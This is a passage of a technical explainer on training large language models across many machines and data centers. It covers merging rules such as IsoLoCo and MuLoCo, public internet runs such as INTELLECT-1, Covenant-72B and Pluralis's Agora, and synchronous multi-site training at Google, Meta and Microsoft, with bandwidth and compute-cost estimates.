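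Thérien and colleagues measured what is lost when learners' weight changes are merged. They continued training a partly trained 416-million-parameter model for 30 steps, either with one learner or with the same batch split among 2 to 16. The merged change aligned less with the single learner's change as the number of learners grew.

They also examined the change in each weight matrix, which is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Averaging AdamW learners sharply reduced these strengths, because patterns the learners share survive the average while those that differ between learners mostly cancel. The radial-directional averaging in Decoupled DiLoCo restores the overall length of the merged change but can't recover the canceled patterns.

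### What better merging recovers

Horoi and colleagues (July 2026) tested five rules that other researchers had developed for merging fine-tuned models. Two of them discard part of each model's changes before merging, and neither beat plain averaging. The best rule, Iso-C, averages the outer gradients and then gives every pattern in a matrix the same strength, so strengths of 4, 1 and 1 would become 2, 2 and 2. Even without outer momentum, Iso-C reached a loss of 2.929 with eight learners, compared with 2.950 for ordinary DiLoCo. They then added momentum and called the result IsoLoCo.

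The table gives the loss relative to synchronous AdamW, at the same number of tokens:

| Learners | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +1.7% | +2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |

At 128 learners, the smaller model was 16.5% worse with DiLoCo and 9.7% worse with IsoLoCo. Most of IsoLoCo's gain over DiLoCo comes from weakening the few strongest patterns. Strengthening the weak ones alone helped much less.

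Some of this gain comes from a better outer step, which also helps a single learner. Compared with its own single-learner version, the smaller model lost 2.8% with eight DiLoCo learners and 1.7% with eight IsoLoCo learners. By that measure, the new rule recovers a bit less than half of the loss from splitting training across learners. The gain also shrinks when learners merge less often, from 0.061 at an interval of 30 steps to 0.017 at 240, so the rule helps least on the slowest links. Horoi and colleagues did not test models above a billion parameters or combine the rule with strong compression.

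MuLoCo makes a similar correction earlier, inside the learners, by replacing AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that gives all the patterns in a matrix about equal strength at every step. Every learner's steps then have nearly the same size, and the merged change stays closer to what a single learner would do. With more than two learners, MuLoCo lost less quality relative to synchronous Muon than DiLoCo lost relative to synchronous AdamW. At 3.1 billion parameters, it also kept most of its quality up to batches of about 8 million tokens, where DiLoCo had already degraded.

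The benefits of the two corrections overlap. With eight learners, IsoLoCo, MuLoCo and their combination finished within about 0.7% of one another, so a company with eight sites could choose either one. With 128 learners, the combination beat MuLoCo by 1.6% and IsoLoCo by 0.9%.

Thérien and colleagues also ran the largest controlled comparison to date, with 15 billion parameters and 305 billion tokens. MuLoCo with 16 learners came close to its single-learner version and matched synchronous AdamW on benchmarks. They extrapolated the settings for all six runs from smaller models, so the baseline might have done better with more tuning.

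### What a small gap costs in compute

Closing a 1% loss gap takes a lot of compute because loss falls slowly with scale. The curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to synchronous training can be used to estimate how much. With eight learners at 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 1.0107 times the synchronous loss. Since loss falls as N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters, making up the difference takes a model 1.0107^(1/0.0953) = 1.12 times as large. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, so total compute grows by a factor of 1.12², or about 25%.

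| Parameters | Learners | Loss gap | Extra compute to close it | Equivalent efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | 3.9% | 123% | 45% |
| 550 million | 8 | 1.7% | 42% | 70% |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% | 25% | 80% |
| 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% | 6% | 94% |

The 80% made up for the first section's example is a fair guess for plain DiLoCo with eight learners at 2.4 billion parameters, compared with a baseline that has no outer step. Compared with single-learner DiLoCo, the gap is 1.5% and the extra compute is about 35%.

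Closing the gap by adding tokens without enlarging the model takes more compute. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model synchronously on extra data by enlarging its batches during half of the steps. With 25% more tokens, the loss fell by 0.47%, and with 50% more it fell by 0.79%. At that rate, making up 1.1% would take almost twice as many tokens. Extra tokens help less in larger batches than in additional steps, so this estimate is probably near the upper end.

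Closing a loss gap of a given percentage also takes a larger percentage increase in compute as models grow. Thérien and colleagues found that their curves predicted larger models much better once they included a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can remove. Their best estimate of the floor is 1.711. Synchronous AdamW at 3.1 billion parameters had a loss of 2.14, which is only about 0.43 above the floor. A 1% gap in total loss is 5% of that remainder, and closing it would take about 28% more compute. At 15 billion parameters, the same formula gives about 50%. The team suspects that the true floor is lower, which would make the increase less steep. Even so, a gap that shrinks from 1% to 0.5% as models grow may still take just as large a percentage increase in compute to close.

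The running example is 66 times larger than the largest model in these comparisons. Its ten trillion tokens are almost eight times the largest token budget, which was the 1.3 trillion Google used for a model of only 2 billion parameters.

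## What have training runs over the public internet shown?

People have used low-communication methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet, almost five times the size of the model in the largest controlled comparison. Public internet runs test the methods in the worst conditions, because links often carry only hundreds of megabits per second and the machines belong to many owners who can withdraw them at any moment. They are weaker evidence about model quality, because the organizers of the large runs did not also train a synchronous copy of the model on the same data. The resulting models can only be compared with others trained on different text.

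### The first runs, in 2024

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on pooled computers, published an open-source version of DiLoCo in July 2024. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four learners in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each learner had eight H100 GPUs, and the links between them carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The learners trained alone for 500 steps, which took about 67 minutes, then spent five minutes, or 6.9% of the time, on the all-reduce. Five minutes is roughly what one would expect, since each of the four learners has to send 26 gigabits at 16-bit precision, which takes three and a half minutes on the slowest link. The fastest learner also waited for the others, and utilization was between 90% and 95%.

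The long interval between merges made the model worse. On the same number of tokens, synchronous training reached a perplexity of 10.52. Four learners reached 10.76 when they merged every 125 steps and 11.14 when they merged every 500, the interval used in the intercontinental run. Merging every 500 steps gave a loss about 2.4% higher than synchronous training.

Jaghouar and colleagues also found a limit on the number of learners. With a 150-million-parameter model, eight learners about matched synchronous training after 88,000 steps (13.73 against 13.68). After 44,000 steps, the eight learners were still far behind, and four would have used the same machines better. The full run used about 2,500 tokens per parameter, even more than the overtrained models in the 2023 DiLoCo tests.

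For its next run, INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens by the end of 2024. Only approved participants could join. Up to 14 machines with eight H100s each worked at once, and machines could join or leave during the run. A new machine could start from the shared weights right after a merge, and when a machine dropped out, the run lost at most that machine's work since the last merge.

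The machines merged their copies of the model every 100 steps and sent 8 bits per value. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they computed for 38 minutes and then synchronized for 8.3 minutes with about 14 machines, for a utilization of 82%. Each machine sent about 149 gigabits per merge, so the effective speed was only 300 megabits per second, because the machines were spread across the world. If they had all been in one country with links of 1 gigabit per second, the same merge would have taken two and a half minutes and utilization would have been 94%. In either case, Streaming DiLoCo, which came out shortly after the run, could have let the machines keep computing during much of the wait.

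The table compares INTELLECT-1 and two later internet runs with models trained on ordinary clusters. The scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models the same way. Compute is estimated using the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. ARC-Challenge tests school science, HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, and MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

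| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²² operations) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
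| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 55 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 84 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 used roughly 30% less compute than LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model. It about matched that model on science questions but scored 6 points lower on HellaSwag and 9 points lower on MMLU. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from DiLoCo and how much from the data.

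### Psyche

Nous Research, a developer of open models, runs Psyche, a network that coordinates participants through the Solana blockchain. Psyche's machines exchange compressed momentum at every step, as in DeMo. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the machines can send only the signs and positions of the largest transformed values, which shrinks the messages more than threefold with practically no loss of information. A first public test in 2024 produced a 15-billion-parameter model, according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*.

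The main run, Consilience, trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, with only approved participants. The model scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, despite using almost five times as much compute. Its score of 24.2 on MMLU is about what random guessing among four answers would give.

The compression is not necessarily to blame. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as ongoing, so the version they tested may not have finished training. The training data also included code and other languages, which these English tests don't measure. Still, the run shows only that the machines can keep training together at this size. Nous Research seems to agree. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as a milestone for "provability" and announces a move to several new models with more attention to performance. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports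 that the company has since post-trained that model on the network and trained a copy conventionally as a check.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the strongest model so far from an internet run. Covenant AI started the run in September 2025 on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for computing, and published the results in March 2026. Anyone could join without approval, but templarresearch wrote in *Checkpoint One* that a competitive participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which few individuals own.

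The run used SparseLoCo, and a round went as follows:

1. Each participant trained its own full copy for 30 steps, in a fixed window of 20 minutes.
2. It compressed its outer gradient by keeping only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the message 146 times smaller than at 32 bits per parameter.
3. It uploaded the result to cloud storage.
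4. A validator program scored the uploads and selected up to 20.
5. Every participant downloaded the selected uploads, averaged them, and started the next round from the same new weights.

The network needs the validator because strangers might submit junk to collect the payment. The validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's contribution. Each participant also has its own assigned text, and a contribution that lowers the loss more on random text than on the assigned text gets a negative score, since its sender probably copied someone else's work. The network also rescales all contributions toward the median size so that no single one can dominate the average.

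Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round and 94.5% utilization, with each machine limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. These figures are inconsistent. At 14 bits for every 64 parameters, one upload is about 16 gigabits, and a participant has to download 19 of them. That takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, which would cut utilization to 67% or less. At 500 mega*bytes* per second it takes 75 seconds, so the most likely explanation is a mix-up of units. In that case, the high utilization is real but requires connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are common in data centers but rare in homes.

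At least 70 participants took part in the run, but participation varied, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. The organizers had scheduled the learning rate to fall as the token count rose, but the low turnout meant that tokens arrived more slowly than planned. About 80,000 steps in, they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. At 110,000 steps the loss stopped improving, so they lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

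The final model is roughly as good as cluster-trained models with similar compute. It used 13% less compute than K2 and beat it on MMLU and both sets of science questions, but lost to it on the other four tests. Lidin and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to differences in data and training recipe. That is plausible, but the same differences could explain the higher scores. LLaMA-2 is also a 2023 model, and training text has improved since. These differences could easily hide a 10% or 20% loss in statistical efficiency.

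The chat version's results are more informative. The team fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network, and it scored 67.4 on MMLU against 67.9 for K2's chat version. It was much better than K2's version at following instructions and much worse at grade-school math. It showed nothing like the collapse that Acker and colleagues saw in their small nanochat model, so rare merging does not always ruin a model for later training.

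0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's claim to the size record. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over 1-gigabit connections. It promised open weights and benchmark scores for a second training run of that model, but that run had only just begun in March 2026. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a training run's size, because compute depends equally on the number of tokens.

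### Splitting the model across the internet

Every learner in DiLoCo must hold the whole model, which is why Covenant-72B required so much hardware from each participant. A gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory could not hold even an 8-billion-parameter model and its optimizer data. SWARM parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each machine only a few layers. It is a form of pipeline parallelism in which several interchangeable machines serve each stage. Each batch takes a partly random route through them, and if one machine fails, the others at its stage can take over.

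Pluralis Research built on this idea for a run that was open to the public from May to June 2026. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. They divided the model's 32 blocks into seven stages. Each machine held one stage, and 8 to 16 machines typically held the same one.
2. A coordinating program, which needs no GPU, sent a sequence of 4,096 tokens to a machine in the first stage. It received the intermediate results, passed them to a machine in the second stage, and so on. Faster machines got more sequences.
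3. The last stage computed the loss, and the gradients went back through the same machines.
4. Once a stage had processed 2,048 sequences, each of its machines took an optimizer step with its own gradients.
5. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged 5% of their weights in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

The backward pass has to use the same machines as the forward pass because the machines' weights drift apart between averaging steps. A different machine would compute the gradient for slightly different weights. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing machines at random for the backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

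Agora's machines keep training after they send their weights to be averaged. When the average comes back, each machine updates its current weights by adding the average minus the weights it had sent. This keeps the training steps it took in the meantime, which Streaming DiLoCo would overwrite.

This approach requires a lot of traffic because data for every token must cross every boundary between stages, and these transfers can't be postponed the way DiLoCo postpones its merges. Each token's intermediate result is a list of 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, one sequence sends 671 megabits across each boundary. That takes over three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second home connection, while the GPU needs about 0.3 seconds for its computation.

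Pluralis gets around this by changing the model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a shared running list of numbers. Avraham and colleagues restrict each layer's output to combinations of about 51 fixed patterns, so a machine can send about 51 numbers per token and the receiver can rebuild the full list exactly. This limits what the model can learn. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same shape.

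Even with this 100-fold compression, the boundary traffic for 500 billion tokens is about 1.2 petabytes, counting each crossing once. The actual traffic was at least double that, because everything passed through the coordinating programs. By a similar count, Covenant's contributors downloaded about 3 petabytes in total, for a run that used 15 times as much computation.

Larger models need less traffic for the same computation. If the list of numbers per token becomes twice as long, the traffic doubles but the computation in each layer quadruples, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calls the square-cube law. For the running example, assume 20,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each and a batch of 10 million tokens. If each of the 8 sites held one-eighth of the layers, a middle site would send 6,400 gigabits per step, compared with 28,000 for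 a full gradient all-reduce. With Pluralis's compression it would send 64 gigabits per step, or 6.4 gigabits per second, which is less than the 29 gigabits per second needed for 4-bit fragments every 24 steps. No site would have to hold a full copy of the model. But if one site lost power, the run would stop unless another site had a copy of its layers. Nobody has shown that such strong compression works for a model of this size.

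### How well the Pluralis run worked

The run lasted 40 days and processed 500 billion tokens (531.8 billion according to the project's website, Pluralis' *What is Agora?*). A total of 330 machines contributed, at most about 60 at a time, and more than half had gaming GPUs. Each machine needed at least 200 megabits per second of download bandwidth and a latency of at most 80 milliseconds. Above that minimum, extra bandwidth made no difference to how much work a machine did. Machines with higher latency did less work, although they also tended to have weaker GPUs.

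Agora processed 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of its GPUs' rated capacity. Pluralis's live dashboard lists 6.74 for a conventional run on eight H100s, so Agora was about 63% as efficient. This figure includes losses from waiting, departing machines and extra computation, so it is closest to goodput multiplied by utilization. Some of the loss is deliberate. Machines recompute intermediate results for the backward pass instead of storing them, and Pluralis kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed, in case some left.

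The effect on quality is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues found that a reliable cluster reached a slightly lower training loss than the internet run, but the cluster trained the same compressed model with the same sparse averaging, for fewer than half the steps. The comparison therefore measures the harm from unreliable machines, which was small, but not the harm from compression. A separate test with a 1-billion-parameter model found no harm from compression over 10,000 steps, but every run in that test also used sparse averaging, so any harm from the averaging remains unmeasured.

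The network tolerated departures well. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. In the 1-billion-parameter tests, training slowed markedly only when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging.

A new machine, though, needed almost seven hours before it contributed anything. It usually started from an outdated checkpoint. It spent 400 steps only receiving averaged weights, then another 100 processing data to warm up its optimizer, without its results counting. Each step took about 50 seconds. A machine that is free only overnight would do only an hour or so of useful work.

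The run was also less decentralized than one might expect from the number of participants. Pluralis alone operated the first and last stages, which had 30% of the computing capacity, and it ran four machines in each middle stage. It therefore had every part of the model, which contributors never did. Only its machines computed the averages, because an unreliable machine would have spoiled the result for everyone. In September 2026, the company tested a new version in which the machines pass intermediate results directly to one another. The test used a 13-billion-parameter model and covered only 62.4 billion tokens.

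### How far behind the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet pretraining runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, at about 5 × 10²³, falls within that range, while the Pluralis run, at 3 × 10²², falls below it. Epoch AI also found that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold per year. If that growth has continued, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold.

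Internet runs use less compute than some open projects, too. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that started in September on donated computing power. The model is a mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

Until 2025, internet training runs were quickly catching up with frontier runs in compute. Epoch AI measured a 600,000-fold increase in the compute of internet runs since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, and calculated that they would reach the frontier in five and a half years if both kinds of run kept growing at the same rates. The runs described here have fallen behind that pace. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis's 2026 runs were much smaller.

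Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques, infrequent merging and 8-bit values. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times larger. The number of participants is a bigger problem. From measurements by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 learners, reaching the same quality would take six times as much compute. This is a long extrapolation, since none of the DiLoCo-style runs over the internet had more than about 20 learners at once.

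The hardest part of training over the public internet is getting the chips. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, with less than 2% of them in any one data center. But few owners lend them out. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, simulated proteins on home computers. At its peak it could have done a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the size of GPT-4's, in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion in equipment, as much as Bitcoin has, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale internet training technically feasible but unlikely this decade. The companies that already own enough chips can afford more efficient data centers and would have little reason to use the public internet.

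## How do companies train one model across several of their own data centers?

A company that owns its data centers can also own the fiber between them. Google and Meta have published the most detail about training across buildings and sites, and both use this fiber to keep training synchronous. Synchronous training loses no statistical efficiency because the model learns what it would have learned in a single building. The drawbacks are the price of the network equipment and the time lost to failures.

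### Google's reports on Gemini

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, its own accelerators, installed in pods of several thousand chips joined by dedicated links. *Gemini* (2023) describes the training of Gemini Ultra, the largest first-generation model, on pods of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers. The Gemini Team split the model across the chips within each pod and used only data parallelism between pods. Google's own network carried the gradients between data centers, and the team found its bandwidth and latency sufficient for ordinary synchronous training. The compiler scheduled the transfers to overlap with computation as much as possible.

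Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 also describes training across several 4,096-chip pods in multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports "synchronous data-parallel training" across several pods of 8,960 newer chips each, again in multiple data centers.

Data parallelism between pods also makes it easier to recover from failures, because another pod always has an intact copy of the model. Google's earlier runs restarted from checkpoints saved periodically to storage. For Gemini 1.0, Google kept redundant copies of the model in the chips' memory and restored a failed part from one of those. Goodput on the largest job rose from 85% to 97%.

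By the time Google trained Gemini 2.5, hardware failures were interrupting the run several times per hour. An ordinary synchronous job would have had to restart each time. *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* explains that Google's Pathways system avoids these restarts because a single program on a CPU machine controls all the accelerators. When a slice of chips fails, that program can redistribute the work among the remaining chips.

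In the Gemini 2.5 run, reorganizing after a failure took tens of seconds, and the job continued at about 97% of its normal speed while the slice recovered. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing, and about half of the remaining time, roughly two minutes per hour, went into these reconfigurations. Four 30-second reconfigurations an hour would add up to that. Four ten-minute waits would have stopped the run for 40 minutes an hour.

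*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0. The Gemini 1.0 figure, published in 2023, counted only time spent on useful new steps. The Gemini 2.5 figure also includes replays and rollbacks made while debugging the model, which were about 4.5% of the computed steps. Excluding them, as the 2023 definition does, goodput would be about 89%. That is still high for a run of this size, and none of the loss the team describes comes from the distance between the data centers.

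Synchronous training also becomes more vulnerable to hardware errors as the number of chips grows. A chip sometimes produces wrong numbers without any error message, and the next all-reduce spreads them to every site. Google's system immediately repeats any step with suspicious results and compares checksums from the individual chips to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault, or about one step in 6,700. Finding a faulty machine now takes minutes. On earlier large runs it could take many hours, and the team then had to redo the steps the machine might have spoiled.

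Google invented DiLoCo, but it has said that it did not train Gemini 1.0 or 2.5 that way. Its published DiLoCo experiments used much smaller models, including a 12-billion-parameter model that it trained across four US regions. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues still used Gemini 2.5 as their example of training across data centers, and described that training as synchronous.

Google's newest network, Virgo, could support much larger runs. Google Cloud advertises that it can connect 134,000 of the latest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. These figures describe what customers could build, not how Google trained Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. Google may have changed its method since Gemini 2.5, but the claim that production Gemini models use DiLoCo is speculation.

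### Why only gradients leave the pod

Google doesn't have to split a model's layers between sites, because one pod can hold a very large model. Each pod that trained Gemini 2.5 has 96 gigabytes of memory per chip, or more than 800 terabytes in total. The weights and optimizer data in the running example take up 12 terabytes, which leaves plenty of room for the computation itself.

Splitting a pod across sites would also be a bad idea, because tensor parallelism needs the bandwidth available inside a pod, while the gradient exchange doesn't. According to Jouppi and colleagues, each chip has six links to its neighbors, and each link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, for a total of 4.8 terabits per second per chip. In the running example, 25 terabits per second between sites was enough for 90% utilization with synchronous training. Five or six of the pod's 8,960 chips together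 have that much bandwidth inside the pod.

Most of the gradient can also travel during the backward pass. Li and colleagues at Meta point out that only the exchange for the first layer, whose gradient comes last, leaves the chips with nothing to do. Suppose that in the running example the backward pass takes 6 of the 10 seconds and the model has 100 equal layers. Each site then has 6 seconds to send 28,000 gigabits, which takes 4.7 terabits per second. The last layer to finish adds 0.06 seconds, so utilization is over 99% with less than a fifth of the 25 terabits per second. (The software must be able to send the next layer before the previous exchange has finished. Otherwise the distance causes the kind of slowdown that Corning's simulation found.)

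In Meta's jobs with 100,000 GPUs, 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings. The links between buildings can carry only between a third and an eighth of what the GPUs could send. The slowest 1% of messages take 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 within a building, but the extra delay doesn't harm data parallelism.

Li and colleagues also give a reason for staying synchronous that is unrelated to bandwidth. They consider only communication schedules that leave the results of the computation unchanged, to avoid interfering with the people who tune and debug the model. If a run goes wrong under DiLoCo, the merging is one more possible cause. That is a real drawback for a company whose researchers change the model all the time, and none of the comparisons of loss or utilization measure it.

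### Fiber within a region

Google's software divides training jobs over several campuses within a region, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Google hasn't said which sites trained Gemini, but the analysis's main candidates include three campuses around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. SemiAnalysis expected these four together to reach a gigawatt by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach the same total by the end of 2025.

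Bandwidth is cheap at these distances. Patel and colleagues explain that permits and digging make up most of the cost of a fiber route. Laying 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200, so companies lay far more than they need. Between data centers less than about 50 km apart, they typically lay thousands of pairs.

The equipment at the ends is also simple. A transceiver, a device about the size of a finger, plugs straight into a network switch and sends 400 gigabits per second as light of one wavelength. A passive filter can combine the signals from 64 transceivers, each with its own wavelength, on one pair of fibers. That gives about 25 terabits per second each way, which is what a site needs in the running example. One pair out of thousands would be enough for 90% utilization, even if the chips waited during the whole exchange.

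Longer routes need more equipment. The light has to pass through an amplifier every 60 to 100 km, and after thousands of kilometers, electronics have to receive and retransmit the signal. Undersea cables are the hardest case because they often contain only 8 to 12 fiber pairs.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless expect latency rather than bandwidth to limit training between regions in the long run. They calculate a 43-millisecond round trip between the US coasts and think synchronous training would struggle with it. This seems too pessimistic for the running example, where even 5,000 km between neighboring sites would add only 0.35 seconds to each 10-second step.

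They also predicted in 2024 that the industry was about to move back to asynchronous training. Neither Google nor Meta has reported such a move, and Meta plans to use synchronous training on its largest cluster.

### Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft

Meta's Prometheus cluster is in New Albany, Ohio, near Columbus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, some ordinary data centers and some quickly built structures, connected by miles of fiber. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of the cluster, with a pretraining goodput of more than 85%. It plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep."

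Prometheus is a single campus, so it proves little about training over long distances and is more useful as evidence of how far synchronous training can grow. The Muse runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which Meta later improved to 54,000. At the improved rate, a job would be interrupted about every 32 minutes on 100,000 GPUs and about every 3 minutes on a million. Salpekar and colleagues, also at Meta, needed about 3 minutes to recover from each failure in 2026, so at that speed a million-GPU job would hardly train at all. With a 30-second recovery, as in the Gemini 2.5 run, it would lose about 16% of its time. Failures may therefore limit the size of a synchronous job before bandwidth does, even at one site.

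OpenAI has said much less, but it confirmed that it used several clusters at once to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In a paper on stabilizing the power use of AI data centers, OpenAI mentions synchronous jobs that take up most of a data center, or several data centers on the same power grid. A grid can cover many states, so this doesn't show how far apart the GPT-4.5 clusters were.

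Microsoft, which hosts much of OpenAI's computing, has been more specific about its network. Its cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, said at the company's Build conference in 2025 that the network between its AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second and allows training across several Azure regions. If this is the capacity of the whole network, the 8 sites of the running example would use half of it by sending 25 terabits per second each. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater site in Atlanta to the first one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber, so the connection is suitable for synchronous data parallelism if enough of the bandwidth is available. But Microsoft announced only a network that could carry such a run, which is weaker evidence than Google's account of runs that it finished.

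Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, considers training across data centers inevitable at the scale that models are reaching, perhaps even across regions. Companies still build the largest single sites they can get power for. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) interprets this as a sign that splitting a run makes training substantially less efficient. That may be true over long distances, but the Gemini figures show no large loss for nearby sites. A company can also prefer one big site for other reasons, such as having fewer buildings to run and more freedom in how it splits the model.

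### A 52-mile link for smaller companies

Equipment makers call the connections between data centers scale-across networks, as opposed to the scale-out networks inside a data center. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* lists Cisco and Marvell among the companies developing routers, switching chips and optical parts for them. Such products could make multi-site training available to companies that don't build their own networks.

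WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, has connected two clusters of Nvidia H200 GPUs that are 52 miles (84 km) apart. Its supplier, DriveNets (2026), reports a bandwidth of 111.2 terabits per second and a latency of 0.9 milliseconds. Light takes 0.42 milliseconds to travel 84 km through fiber, so the latency figure is about right for a round trip.

The table shows how long one gradient exchange in the running example would take at this and other bandwidths, if every site had such a connection and the chips waited for the transfer. Patel and colleagues made the forecasts in 2024.

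| Connection | Bandwidth per site, each way | Transfer time per step | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fiber pair with 64 wavelengths | 25 terabits per second | 1.1 seconds | 90% |
| WhiteFiber's link | 111 terabits per second | 0.25 seconds | 98% |
| Forecast between regions | 1,000 terabits per second | 0.03 seconds | 99.7% |
| Forecast within a region | 5,000 terabits per second | 0.006 seconds | 99.9% |

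WhiteFiber's link has more than four times the 25 terabits per second that the running example needs. If DriveNets counted both directions together, as network companies sometimes do, the link would have half as much bandwidth each way, and utilization would still be 95%. Latency would add at most 13 milliseconds to a step, even if the 0.9 milliseconds were for one direction only. On these numbers, a company could train a trillion-parameter model synchronously at sites 50 miles apart with equipment it can buy today.

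DriveNets goes further and describes the two clusters as a single supercluster, but whether they can work as one depends on their size. An H200 usually has a 400-gigabit network port, so the link can carry the full output of 278 GPUs. If there are thousands at each site, they can't all communicate across the link as fast as they do locally, and the company should keep tensor parallelism within each site. To validate the link, DriveNets and WhiteFiber compared the performance of GPU racks at the same site with that of one rack at each site. Racks of this kind hold at most a few dozen GPUs, so the comparison tests the effect of distance better than the effect of many racks competing for the link. DriveNets says synchronized bursts of traffic are the main difficulty in training across sites.

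The company calls this the first commercial deployment of long-distance scale-across networking for AI. That may be true of networks sold to customers, but Google was training Gemini across data centers on its private network by 2023.

### A 9,000-mile link

Few companies have even one dedicated fiber pair between continents. On November 2, 2026, Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek started after leaving OpenAI that January, reported a training run for that situation. The company trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two dissimilar clusters 9,000 miles apart. The link between them carried 25 gigabits per second, a thousandth of what one fiber pair carries with 64 wavelengths.

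Standard synchronous training would be very slow over this link. If the 32 billion parameters include all the sub-networks, one gradient is 512 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter. With two sites, each would send that amount once per step, which would take 20 seconds. The distance adds only about 0.15 seconds per round trip. Merging every 24 steps with 4 bits per value, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, would cut the average to about 5 gigabits, or 0.2 seconds, per step.

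Core Automation reports that its model, trained on two continents, needed about 1% fewer bits per byte than one from standard training, meaning it predicted text slightly better. Bits per byte is similar to the loss, but it is measured per byte instead of per token, so it doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

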